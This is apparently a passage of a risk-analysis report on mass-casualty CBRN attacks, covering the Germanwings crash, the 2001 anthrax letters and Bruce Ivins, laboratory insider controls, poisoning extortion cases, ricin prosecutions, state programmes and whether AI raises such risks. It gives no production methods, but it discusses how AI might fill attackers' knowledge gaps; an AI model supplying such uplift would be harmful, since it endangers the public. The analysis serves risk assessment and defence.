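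### The Germanwings crash

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until he was alone in the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing himself and the other 149 people on board. The crash is probably the best evidence for the view that a suicidal person may use the deadliest means at hand.

*Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes a pilot who hid a serious illness. He had recovered from severe depression in 2009, but symptoms returned in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the aviation authorities. He probably feared losing his right to fly, and he had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. Gulf Times' *Doctor urged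 psychiatric hospital for Germanwings pilot before crash* adds that prosecutors found he had researched ways to kill himself.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentional Acts* quotes BEA's conclusion that the crash was a "deliberate and planned action". BEA found that on the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, the co-pilot repeatedly selected a dangerously low altitude before returning to a normal setting. In an earlier case, in November 2013, a pilot deliberately crashed a Mozambican airliner in Namibia, killing all 33 people aboard.

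The co-pilot did not have to learn or acquire anything for the attack. He had begun flight training in 2008 and qualified as a Germanwings co-pilot in 2014, when his instructors rated him above standard. His symptoms returned only after that, less than four months before the crash. A novice who decided to kill with a CBRN weapon would still have to learn the skills and acquire the materials. BEA's account also gives no reason to think that he wanted the passengers dead for its own sake, and he may not have cared enough about them to choose another way to die.

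The case therefore strongly supports one part of the latent-pool argument, that some suicidal people will kill a large number of strangers without a gun, a cause or a face-to-face encounter if they already have the means. It provides little evidence about whether such people would spend months obtaining the means. Airline pilots have access to an aircraft every working day, and almost none has ever used it this way.

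### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that 100 people a year, worldwide, attack strangers indiscriminately. Suppose also that 5 percent of them could persist in a long technical project and that 10 percent of those would give up their usual weapon for a CBRN one that seemed attainable. Then:

100 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 candidates a year

That works out to one person every two years who would make a serious start. The three inputs are invented, and the result is proportional to each.

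| Assumption | Attackers a year | Able to persist | Willing to switch | Candidates a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Fewer attackers | 20 | 5% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Less persistence | 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| AI shortens the project | 100 | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Strong attachment to guns | 100 | 5% | 1% | 0.05 |
| A famous attack to copy | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| All three low | 20 | 1% | 1% | 0.002 |
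| Persistence and switching both high | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The answers range from one candidate in 500 years to one every five weeks. Only the number of attackers is supported by much data, and even that depends on the definition. Schildkraut and colleagues identified 370 American shootings, or about 14 a year. Peterson and Densley cite estimates that the United States has 16 to 26 percent of the world's public mass shootings. If that share holds under the broader definition, there would be roughly 55 to 90 a year worldwide. Attacks with knives and vehicles would add to this. But American Community Media's *Dispelling the Myths Surrounding Gun Violence and Mass Shootings* describes a Columbia University database of 2,300 mass murders worldwide since 1900, an average of only about 18 a year, though records from earlier decades are surely incomplete.

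The planning figures are weak evidence at best of the share of these attackers able to persist. There are no data on the share willing to switch to a CBRN weapon, because hardly any of them has had one within reach. Analysts who work on AI thresholds face the same gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes the number of attackers in its formula for biological risk but gives it no value, even an illustrative one.

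The inputs are also unlikely to stay constant. Peterson and Densley describe research suggesting that mass shootings cluster in time and that some attackers treat earlier ones as scripts. Bostrom likewise expects imitators once someone has carried out a destructive act. The share willing to switch could therefore stay close to zero for decades and then jump after a single successful attack. AI could raise both shares at once by shortening the work.

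The calculation also leaves out people who want to kill many strangers but have never attacked anyone, perhaps because they cannot get a gun or could not bring themselves to use one. These people do not appear in databases of attackers. But any one candidate would still be unlikely to carry out a successful attack. Half a candidate a year would produce one successful attack every 400 years at the one in two hundred chance of success from the invented three-stage example, or one every 20 years at a one in ten chance.

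## Scientists and laboratory insiders

Working microbiologists have already learned, through years of legitimate study, the science that a mass shooter would have to learn before using a biological weapon. But they almost always lack a motive to attack. If Righetti is right that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in a given year, 100,000 capable people would produce, on average, less than one attempt a decade. Each attempt would add more to the risk than an attempt by a novice, though. If a trained attacker has a one in ten chance of success and a novice has one in two hundred, one trained attacker adds as much to the expected number of successful attacks as 20 novices.

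An insider can also use an employer's laboratory and materials. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) list 71 incidents, most of them accidents. They argue that the 2001 anthrax letters were possible only because a research laboratory held the samples and had given someone experience handling them.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The notes carried the date of the 11 September attacks and praised Allah, so they looked like the work of jihadists. The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts 22 people infected, five of whom died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York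 and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for more than three years.

The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case. At first they could not tell whether a state, a terrorist organization or an individual was responsible. By 2007 genetic tests had led them to a single batch of spores at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, had created the batch and was in charge of it. He killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

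Ivins never stood trial, and the evidence against him is circumstantial. Shortly before each mailing he spent long hours alone in the laboratory at night, which was not his habit before or afterwards, and he could not explain why. Investigators ruled out everyone else with access to the batch for lack of skill or opportunity. This argument by elimination is only as strong as the genetic link that determined the list of suspects.

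The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science. The National Academies' summary, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), reports that the spores in the letters shared several genetic features with the Army's batch, as the FBI had found, but that investigators had not fully explored other explanations, such as the same mutations arising independently. The review committee also found problems with the collection of samples that the FBI used for comparison. It took no position on Ivins's guilt. Its chair, Alice Gast, told reporters that the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The FBI said in a reply, which the US Department of Justice published, that the investigation as a whole had decided the case, not the science alone.

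The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports that some of Ivins's colleagues defended his innocence. He is still by far the most likely culprit, because the committee's doubts weaken the genetic link but don't implicate anyone else. But if he was innocent, any lesson about insiders drawn from his case could be wrong.

### Why Ivins might have done it

Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years. By the summer of 2001 the existing vaccine was failing its potency tests, critics were blaming it for illnesses among Gulf War veterans, and his managers were considering moving him to another disease. After the anthrax letters, regulators approved the vaccine and his programme revived. The US Department of Justice sees the threat to his life's work as a motive, and his severe mental health problems as part of the explanation.

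A court-ordered panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, later reviewed Ivins's medical history and concluded that he wanted revenge as well as personal and professional validation, according to The Washington Times (2011). The panel was not fully independent, since CBS News reports that its chairman had consulted with the FBI on the anthrax investigation. Ivins's programme benefited from the attacks, but this does not prove that he planned them for that purpose. Shortly after his death, The Washington Times (2008) wrote that nobody would ever know the motive for sure.

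If Ivins wanted to save the vaccine, he needed public alarm but not mass death. The first letters included advice to take penicillin, and the later ones named anthrax. Someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to include such warnings. The case is therefore good evidence that a trained insider may use a biological weapon, but weak evidence that one would seek mass casualties. The letters killed two postal workers but none of the three men named on the envelopes, so even a leading expert either failed to foresee whom the letters would harm or did not care.

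Ivins may later have planned a larger killing. In July 2008 he threatened in group therapy to kill co-workers, and agents found a bulletproof vest and hundreds of rounds of ammunition in his home. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) quotes the panel's view that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment prevented a mass shooting. He had lost access to all laboratories that March, so the case does not establish that he preferred guns, but it suggests that an expert without a laboratory may fall back on the same weapons as other attackers.

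### Recruits and believers

Ivins already had the skill and, it seems, a private grievance, whereas a terrorist organization starts with a motive and has to find people with the skill. Al-Qaeda recruited Yazid Sufaat and the microbiologist Rauf Ahmed for its anthrax work. After the American invasion of Afghanistan ended that work, Sufaat was still committed enough to try to restart it in Malaysia, though he had lost his laboratory and the organization's protection.

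More recently, Indian authorities have accused a doctor of planning to poison crowds for the Islamic State. Police in Gujarat arrested Syed Ahmed Mohiuddin, who had a medical degree from China, in November 2025. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026) reports that the National Investigation Agency (NIA), India's counterterrorism agency, charged him and two other men in May 2026. The agency alleges that they planned to use ricin, a plant toxin, in public places, and that they recruited young people under the direction of handlers abroad. According to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026), Mohiuddin allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory.

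A special court in Ahmedabad refused Mohiuddin bail, the newspaper Gujarat Samachar reported on 10 August 2026. The judge reasoned that a doctor must have known how dangerous ricin is, though the refusal of bail is not a conviction. Prosecutors told the court that Mohiuddin had met a handler on Telegram in 2025, sent him a video pledging loyalty, and travelled to Gujarat to collect 100,000 rupees, a little over $1,000.

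If the allegations are true, they are strong evidence of intent but much weaker evidence of capability. Prosecutors listed three pistols and 30 cartridges among the items from his journey, but no ricin. Doctors learn what a poison does to a patient, which is different from knowing how to make one or use it against a crowd. Ricin is also not contagious, so the plot would not have required the skills that cause the most concern about biologists.

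### Does education protect against violence?

Many of the 79 jihadists whom Bergen and Pandey studied were graduates. This gives little support to the idea that educated people are unlikely to become terrorists because they have more to lose and other ways to pursue their goals. But all 79 took part in major attacks, and organizations presumably choose their more capable members for those, so the sample probably exaggerates how educated jihadists are in general.

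Doctors have a duty to preserve life, but that doesn't guarantee they won't join an attack either. On 10 November 2025 a car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort killed 11 people. The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) names the ten people accused by the agency. Five have the title of doctor, including the alleged main attacker, who died in the explosion. Another of the accused, who is not titled doctor, allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and explosive mixtures. If the charges are correct, several medically trained people formed a cell and chose a bomb rather than a weapon that drew on their medical training.

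There is no good evidence on whether life scientists are more or less prone to violence than other graduates. Ivins, Ahmed and the virologist who ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme are too few cases across several decades to establish a rate. To estimate one, an analyst would need to compare life scientists' share of the graduates in violent groups with their share of all graduates of similar age, sex and country. The high share of engineers among jihadists is weak evidence about microbiologists, who may differ in temperament, career prospects and politics. Aum attracted its scientists through yoga and meditation, and al-Qaeda went looking for them, so even a profession with few people inclined to extremism could supply the one or two a programme needs.

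### How laboratories check their staff

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens guard against their own employees in three main ways. Personnel reliability checks examine a person's background, health and conduct before granting access, and ideally continue afterwards. A two-person rule requires a second authorized person to be present during sensitive work. Peer reporting relies on colleagues to report a co-worker whose behaviour worries them.

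Reliability checks failed in Ivins's case, although the panel found that the disqualifying information was "readily available in the medical record" for anyone who pursued it, as quoted by Good Morning America. One therapist described a history of homicidal threats and plans dating back to graduate school. The Washington Times reports that Ivins left his mental illness off his medical forms and that officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour. The panel believed his history should have kept him from holding a security clearance or working with dangerous pathogens.

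A stricter rule about mental illness might have excluded Ivins, but it would give other employees a reason to hide an illness, as the Germanwings co-pilot did. Most people with a psychiatric diagnosis never hurt anyone, so threats and past crimes are better grounds for refusing access. Ivins had burgled two sorority houses, and an employer could have treated that as a warning without asking about his diagnosis.

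A two-person rule would have forbidden the most suspicious part of his conduct, the nights alone in the laboratory. The US Department of Justice describes a commercial laboratory that held some of the same spores. Its researchers worked side by side during the day, and two employees were always present on the only four nights when anyone stayed late. This helped investigators rule out its staff. The rule can therefore protect honest researchers from suspicion as well as make theft harder, although it makes research slower and more expensive. It offers little protection if the two people conspire.

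Reporting Ivins would have been difficult for his peers. He told friends and former colleagues that he was under great strain, but so are many scientists whose projects are failing. They knew him as a respected specialist, and reporting him could have ended his career over what looked like an ordinary bad year. Some months after the attacks, Ivins himself tested his building for anthrax without permission, found it only where he worked, and cleaned it up without telling anyone. He did not lose access to all laboratories until March 2008, when he failed to report an accident promptly, according to CBS News.

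### The cost of suspecting the innocent

The FBI's interest in another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became widely known in August 2002. He had worked at the Army institute until 1999 with access to the same strain of anthrax, he knew how an attack by mail might work, and he had been taking an antibiotic used to treat anthrax. All of this had an innocent explanation. People in biodefence often devised attack scenarios for training, and the drug was also suitable for an infection he had. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch in question, but by then he had lived under public suspicion for years.

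Investigators made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people and looked closely at more than 400. If Ivins acted alone, all but one were innocent. Routine screening can put even more innocent people under suspicion for each attacker it finds. If a country had 10,000 researchers with relevant skills, and one in a million would attempt an attack each year, it could expect one attempt a century. A yearly check that caught every attacker but wrongly flagged 1 percent of these researchers would produce about 100 false alarms a year, or 10,000 for each attacker.

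A psychological profile is unlikely to identify dangerous insiders. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel on Ivins believed a profile of the bioterrorist exists. Measures that apply to everyone, such as the two-person rule, avoid singling people out and may keep researchers more willing to report a worry, because they can do so without first accusing someone.

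### What one specialist still lacks

Even among Ivins's colleagues, few could have done what investigators think he did. When the FBI asked a microbiologist at another Army facility who else might have had the skill and equipment to make spores of that quality, he named about 12 people, though he did not know every laboratory's staff. The commercial laboratory employed hundreds of scientists but sometimes had to call Ivins because nobody there could answer its questions about anthrax.

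A narrow definition of "capable" greatly raises the estimated rate of attempts. Suppose the letters were the only attack of their kind in 35 years. If 30,000 people could have carried it out throughout that time, the rate is about one attack a year for every million capable people. If only 12 could, it is one for every 420. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because a single case is consistent with almost any rate, and the letters fell far short of the scale Righetti had in mind. But the gap between them shows why an analyst cannot multiply a rate based on one definition by a head count based on another.

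A biological attack draws on several fields, and a specialist is usually an expert in only one. The specialist may not know the basics of a neighbouring field or the likely reason an experiment failed, a problem Aum's virologist had when he turned to bacteria. AI is well suited to filling such gaps in knowledge, particularly for users who can recognize a bad answer. Its advice helps much less when someone lacks practised technique, equipment, materials or time to work unobserved.

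*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats AI mainly as a way for malicious people to attack more efficiently and effectively. As of September 2025, Chin had found no credible claims that AI models were suggesting new routes to biological weapons. That observation is more than a year old, and an AI program has since designed new viruses that infect bacteria. A trained biologist could make more use of such a design than a novice, because someone still has to turn it into a living organism. For the same reason, AI might help a rogue specialist considerably without producing anything new to science, by answering the questions that the commercial laboratory used to ask Ivins.

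## Poisoners, extortionists and killing for profit

Most criminals who use poison have ordinary aims, such as getting money or killing one person. Mass death would not help them and would often ruin the plan. Bruce Ivins may have had a less ordinary motive, which was to save his vaccine programme.

### Why extortion depends on restraint

An extortionist is selling a promise not to attack. The victim has to believe that an attack is likely if they refuse and much less likely if they pay. Paying makes financial sense only if:

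(chance of attack after refusing − chance of attack after paying) × loss from an attack > sum demanded

Suppose a blackmailer demands $400,000 from a food company that would lose $20 million if someone poisoned its products. If the company thinks paying would cut the chance of an attack from 10 percent to 2 percent, paying reduces its expected loss by $1.6 million, four times the demand. If it thinks the blackmailer means to kill people anyway, paying saves nothing. Killing a hundred people would suggest that paying won't stop the blackmailer, although one death might prove that the threat is real.

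More deaths also bring a larger police investigation. A suicidal gunman may not care about this, but an extortionist has to stay free long enough to collect and spend the money.

| Crime | What the offender wants | Likely effect of many deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Personal poisoning | The death of a chosen victim | Draws attention to a death that might have passed as natural |
| Extortion | Money or some other concession | Makes the promise to stop hard to believe |
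| Market manipulation | A fall in a company's share price | May raise the profit, but also the risk of discovery |
| Product tampering | Any of these, or simply to cause harm | Depends on the aim |

Product tampering can serve different motives, so investigators can find a poisoned packet and still not know what the poisoner wanted.

### The Tylenol deaths

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of Tylenol, a common painkiller, that someone had laced with cyanide. ABA Journal's *Chicago Tylenol murders* describes a letter whose writer demanded $1 million to stop the killings and boasted of how little they had cost. Investigators traced the envelope to a Chicago travel agency, and from there to James Lewis, whose wife had gone unpaid when the agency closed. The couple had left Chicago weeks before the deaths. A jury convicted Lewis of extortion, but prosecutors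 never charged him with the murders.

The killer's motive is therefore unknown. If Lewis was not the killer, he was trying to profit from someone else's murders, which made his threat believable without his having to poison anyone.

### The Monster with 21 Faces

In March 1984, masked gunmen in Japan kidnapped Katsuhisa Ezaki, the president of the confectionery company Ezaki Glico, and demanded a billion yen and 100 kilograms of gold. He escaped after 65 hours. In May, a gang calling itself the Monster with 21 Faces claimed to have put cyanide in Glico's sweets. According to CrimeReads' *Japan's most notorious kidnapping is still unsolved*, nobody found cyanide in a Glico product, but the company recalled its goods across the country and laid off thousands of workers. Papers Past's *Sweet industry turning sour*, a March 1985 newspaper report, said Glico's annual sales were expected to fall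 by 23 percent and its pre-tax profit by 82 percent.

The gang moved on to another confectioner, Morinaga, and this time it did leave poisoned sweets in shops. AP's *Extortionists wants $400,000 to end candy poisonings* (1984) reports that until then every poisoned packet had carried a clear warning. The gang now threatened to leave the warnings off, and more than 44,000 police officers patrolled the shops. The Japan Times' *Clock ticking on Glico-Morinaga cases* (1999) lists "mass poisoning attempts" among the gang's crimes, but the labels fit extortion better. By labelling the packets, the gang could prove that it had poison and could get it into shops, while keeping deaths as a threat with which to demand money.

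The gang gave at least two companies detailed instructions for handing over cash, and both times police saw a suspicious man nearby. This makes it doubtful that, as CrimeReads writes, the gang never bothered to collect the cash it routinely demanded. It may have wanted the money but decided that collecting it was too dangerous. The police never established that anyone paid. The letters stopped in August 1985, after a police superintendent had killed himself over the failed hunt, and nobody was ever arrested.

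One theory was that the gang made its money by betting that Glico's shares would fall. By March 1985 the shares were 20 to 32 percent below their January 1984 peak, so a well-timed $1 million bet could have made $200,000 to $320,000 even if no ransom was paid. The police considered stock manipulators and cleared them.

Market manipulation is still worth taking seriously as a motive, because it is the only crime in the table whose profit could grow with the number of deaths. The manipulator doesn't have to promise to stop or get the victim to cooperate. But an unusually large and well-timed bet leaves a record, and a real catastrophe would bring intense scrutiny of anyone who had profited. It might also close the market before the manipulator could cash in.

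### The threat to infant formula in New Zealand

In November 2014 Jeremy Kerr, a New Zealand businessman, wrote anonymously to the dairy company Fonterra and the farmers' organization Federated Farmers. He threatened to release infant formula containing the pesticide 1080 in China and one other market unless New Zealand stopped using the pesticide by 27 March 2015. He enclosed samples of contaminated formula, which together held enough poison to kill between 13 and 33 infants.

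The letters attacked government science and the political process, and the Ministry for Primary Industries' *MPI supporting police with infant formula contamination threat response* described the threat as an apparent protest. Police assessed about 2,600 people who had opposed 1080 or expressed strong views about it. But Kerr earned royalties from a competing pest poison, averaging about NZ$101,000 a year over the previous five years. In *R v Kerr*, the sentencing judge, Venning (2016), found it proved beyond reasonable doubt that Kerr was under financial pressure and intended to benefit from a ban on 1080. Kerr expected only a modest rise in sales, and the judge accepted that he might also have had other reasons.

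The deadline passed without an attack. The New Zealand Parole Board's *Jeremy Hamish KERR* (2019) records that he was sentenced to eight and a half years for blackmail and that the court found no evidence he had meant to carry out the threat. The estimated cost to everyone affected was more than NZ$32 million, over 300 times his yearly royalties. An industry representative told the NZ Herald that the scare had put some smaller exporters out of business.

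Kerr had demanded a policy change, so he never had to collect any money. An analyst who classified the threat by its wording would have called it political and been at least partly wrong. The financial motive became clear only because the court held a separate hearing on it, where business associates and a detective gave evidence. Few threats are examined that closely, so data on motives presumably contain similar mistakes.

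### Crimes with biological agents

In *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, Carus (1998) tried to collect every publicly known case since 1900 in which someone used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in a biological agent or toxin. The study excludes chemical poisons such as cyanide and the pesticide 1080. Its last revision covers cases through the end of 2000 and lists 180 as confirmed.

| Type of offender | Confirmed cases | Agent used | People harmed | Deaths |
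|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist | 27 | 5 | 751 | 0 |
| Criminal | 56 | 16 | 130 | 10 |
| Uncertain | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Criminals account for 31 percent of all cases, or about two-thirds of those where the type of offender is known. Nearly all the uncertain cases are anthrax hoaxes, and Carus thinks most of them would turn out to be criminal too.

Of the 56 criminal cases, 17 involved murder, 13 extortion and nine an attempt to terrorize people. None involved mass murder, although the aim is unknown in seven. This is partly because Carus classes anyone with an ideological goal as a terrorist rather than a criminal, which would include a believer trying to bring on the apocalypse. But someone who wanted to kill a crowd out of spite would still count as a criminal, and no confirmed case fits that description.

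Few of the crimes hurt many people. One exception was the Japanese doctor Mitsuru Suzuki, who infected about 66 patients and health workers with typhoid and dysentery before his arrest in 1966. He allegedly wanted revenge for his treatment as a trainee, though he may also have been creating cases for his own research. The other 15 criminal uses harmed an average of about four people each.

Extortionists rarely had the agent they threatened to use. The only known exception was Michael Just, who had a doctorate in microbiology and was convicted in 1996 of threatening to contaminate milk. This makes sense, since a blackmailer needs to frighten the victim and can often do so without a weapon.

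The figures omit any poisoning that passed as a natural death. Forty of the 56 criminal cases date from the 1990s, which may reflect better records as well as more crime. In a later review, *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) warns that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or rest on poor evidence. Even so, a summary of that review, *What do we really know about the history of biological weapons use?* (2015), reports the same general pattern, with illicit use more common than many people realize but relatively limited in its effects.

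### What a ricin charge reveals

Ricin cases often make alarming headlines because the law treats the toxin as a biological weapon. But a possession charge may not show how many people, if any, the defendant wanted to harm.

In October 2026 a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a 34-year-old man from East Cleveland on two counts, one under the biological weapons law and one for possessing a toxin as a "restricted person". Salley (2026), in *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, reports that the indictment alleges he knowingly possessed ricin, but Salley mentions no intended victim or purpose. His conviction over a 2012 attempt to blow up a bridge is good evidence that he was once willing to take part in a serious attack, but it does not establish what he wanted the ricin for. He has not been convicted of the new charges.

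A month earlier, police in Hastings, Michigan, had arrested another man over ricin. Traces of the poison in a ground-floor flat led to an evacuation (Spidel, 2026, *A 24-year-old man is accused of making ricin inside a Hastings apartment*), and the incident also disrupted a hospital emergency room (Delaney, 2026, *Arrest made in ricin exposure case in Hastings*). The prosecutor alleged that the man had possessed, used and released ricin, but he was charged with unlawful possession or use causing property damage, not with trying to kill anyone.

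Sometimes investigators never learn why a person had a poison. Carus describes Thomas Lavy, an Arkansas survivalist whom police arrested in 1995 on charges related to ricin. He killed himself before anyone had established why he had it. In other cases the authorities allege a plan for mass poisoning, as they did against Chkhikvishvili in New York and the doctor in Gujarat.

These examples are too few to show what share of ricin defendants wanted mass casualties. Estimating that share would require counting all ricin prosecutions and recording the aim alleged in the court papers for each. Until someone does this, analysts should not treat the number of ricin arrests as a measure of how many people are planning mass-casualty attacks.

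### Whether AI changes the incentive

The three extortion cases and all of Carus's data predate chatbots, so any judgement about AI has to rest on how these crimes work.

AI could make a bluff more convincing by helping an ignorant sender write fluently and use the correct technical terms. But lack of knowledge has seldom stopped anyone from bluffing. Of Carus's 180 cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes. MPR News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) describes an Oklahoma man accused of sending powder to hundreds of public officials just before the midterm elections. The FBI said the powders were yeast or flour, though it had not fully tested every letter. AI might increase the number of plausible threats more than their effect. If companies receive many well-written threats, they may start to ignore any that come without physical proof, which a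 chatbot cannot supply. Better prose also can't do much to convince a victim that the blackmailer will stop once paid.

AI might make it easier to poison one person. Some earlier murderers had to find a doctor willing to help. In India in 1933, Benoyendra Pandey had his brother killed with plague bacteria that a physician had cultured. AI could supply some of that physician's knowledge, but not his laboratory skills. This would probably lead to more attempts to kill individuals, which is a serious harm but not a mass-casualty attack. Some attempts could also hurt bystanders, as the anthrax letters did, because a poisoner who relies on advice they do not understand may misjudge the danger.

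Criminals could contribute more to the risk as suppliers than as attackers. A criminal who has no wish for mass death may still sell materials or expertise to someone who does. Sellers still have reason to be cautious, because a massacre would draw far more investigators than a single murder. They can also make money by cheating their customers. According to Bergen, al-Qaeda very likely bought radioactive waste when it wanted material for a bomb. If so, the seller made money without bringing the group any closer to a nuclear weapon.

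AI could help a chemist with debts produce something new to sell in such a market, or help a swindler pass off worthless goods as a weapon. It could also help buyers detect fraud, although a novice would still need equipment and skill to test what they had bought. None of the criminals in these cases is known to have sold a working CBRN weapon to a terrorist group, so there is no past rate of such sales from which to estimate AI's effect.

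## States and the supply of weapons to proxies

Governments own nearly all the CBRN weapons that could kill thousands of people. A terrorist group that got one from a government would avoid the recruiting, laboratory work and failed tests that defeated Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Several governments have given their proxies rockets, money and training for decades, but there is no public record of any of them giving a terrorist organization a nuclear or biological weapon. This is partly because governments mostly want these weapons for purposes that a proxy could do little to serve.

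### What governments want from these weapons

Deterrence is the most familiar purpose, but chemical and biological weapons are poorly suited to it. A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. Treaties ban both kinds, and *Chemical weapons and security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), counts 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention at the end of 2025. A government that admitted to having such weapons would invite sanctions, so it usually has to rely on rumour to deter enemies.

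Rulers may also want chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because they are weak at home. Those who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty rather than skill and keep the branches of the military from talking to one another, which makes the army worse at fighting. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that such rulers pursue these weapons to compensate when they face a foreign threat. In an abstract reproduced in Pandora Report's *Koblentz on Viral Warfare, Cyber Security, Chem/Bio, and Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (2013), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz argues that research on the spread of these weapons had concentrated on foreign threats, although governments without political legitimacy may also use them against their own people. Syria under Bashar al-Assad was the obvious example. A ruler of this kind has little reason to share a nerve agent with an armed group, because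 the group might use it against him.

Armies also use chemicals in battle. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals" and expresses concern about reports from Sudan. SIPRI more cautiously describes the claims about Ukraine and Sudan as allegations.

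Some governments also want poisons for assassination, which requires only a tiny amount. None of these purposes requires killing thousands of foreign civilians, so a state can have an active programme without any interest in the kind of attack a terrorist group might want to carry out.

### Which states the United States accuses

The US State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025) defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep biological agents for possible use as weapons. The report covers 2024 and raises concerns about four countries. All four belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons, whose members are supposed to exchange information about their research every year.

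| Country | US judgement | What the country has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Nothing to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | Some defensive studies, but no biodefence programme |
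| China | Has done toxin research that raises concern, and may not have eliminated an older programme | A report every year since 1989, none disclosing an offensive programme |

The State Department's wording about Iran is much weaker than its wording about Russia. American officials do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open, so the finding does not meet the department's definition of a programme.

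Russia rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said an earlier edition of the report lacked conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The public version does contain little evidence that outsiders could check, and American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 turned out to be false. But official denials have an even worse record. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty in 1975 and ran an offensive programme anyway, as Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992. The treaty has no inspectors who could check either side's account.

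### Two assassinations with nerve agents

In February 2017 two women attacked Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The women said that some men had hired them for what they thought was a television prank. Several North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia the same day, and North Korea denied any involvement. The plot was almost the opposite of arming a proxy, because the women who delivered the poison did not choose the target, hold a supply or even know what they were carrying.

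In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. Both survived. British authorities blamed serving officers of the same intelligence service, but Russia denies the accusation. Four months later Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection to Skripal, died after coming into contact with the poison in a discarded perfume bottle. If trained officers can lose track of a nerve agent in this way, a government that gave one to a militia would have to expect worse.

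Britain charged two suspects within six months, and Western governments expelled more than a hundred Russian diplomats, a mild response to the use of a banned weapon in a foreign city. A state that helped to kill thousands would presumably be punished far more heavily, so the two cases are better evidence of how states handle these weapons than of what would deter them from transferring one. A government that wants to kill a particular person also has an obvious reason to use people it can direct closely.

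### The argument against a transfer

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *The Sham of All Fears* that a state would not give terrorists a nuclear weapon. They reason that a leader who did not care about retaliation could attack directly, with missiles or special forces, so using a proxy would make sense only if it concealed the leader's role.

The Wilson Quarterly's research summary *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) describes two risks for a state that tries to hide its role in an attack by giving a weapon to a proxy. The group might attack a different target, or it might reveal where the weapon came from. To reduce these risks, the state would have to choose an experienced group that it had trusted for years. But investigators who identified that group would look first at its known sponsors. The state could then face devastating retaliation, possibly for an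 attack at a time and place it had never approved.

Past attacks give some indication of how likely investigators are to identify the group responsible. Lieber and Press examined more than 18,000 terrorist attacks from 1998 to 2008. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, notes that researchers could name the attacker in only 40 to 45 percent of all cases. The rate was much higher for deadly attacks. Lieber and Press's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives 73 percent for attacks that killed at least 100 people. Investigators attributed 36 of the 37 attacks (97 percent) that killed ten or more people on the soil of the United States or a major ally.

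These figures probably overstate the danger to a secretive sponsor. Many terrorist groups want credit for their attacks, but a group secretly working for a state would try to avoid it. In reply to a similar doubt, Press said that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them. That answers the doubt for one attack, but it doesn't show how many of the other attributions depended on a claim of responsibility. The sample of 37 is also small, so the true attribution rate could be as low as about 86 percent.

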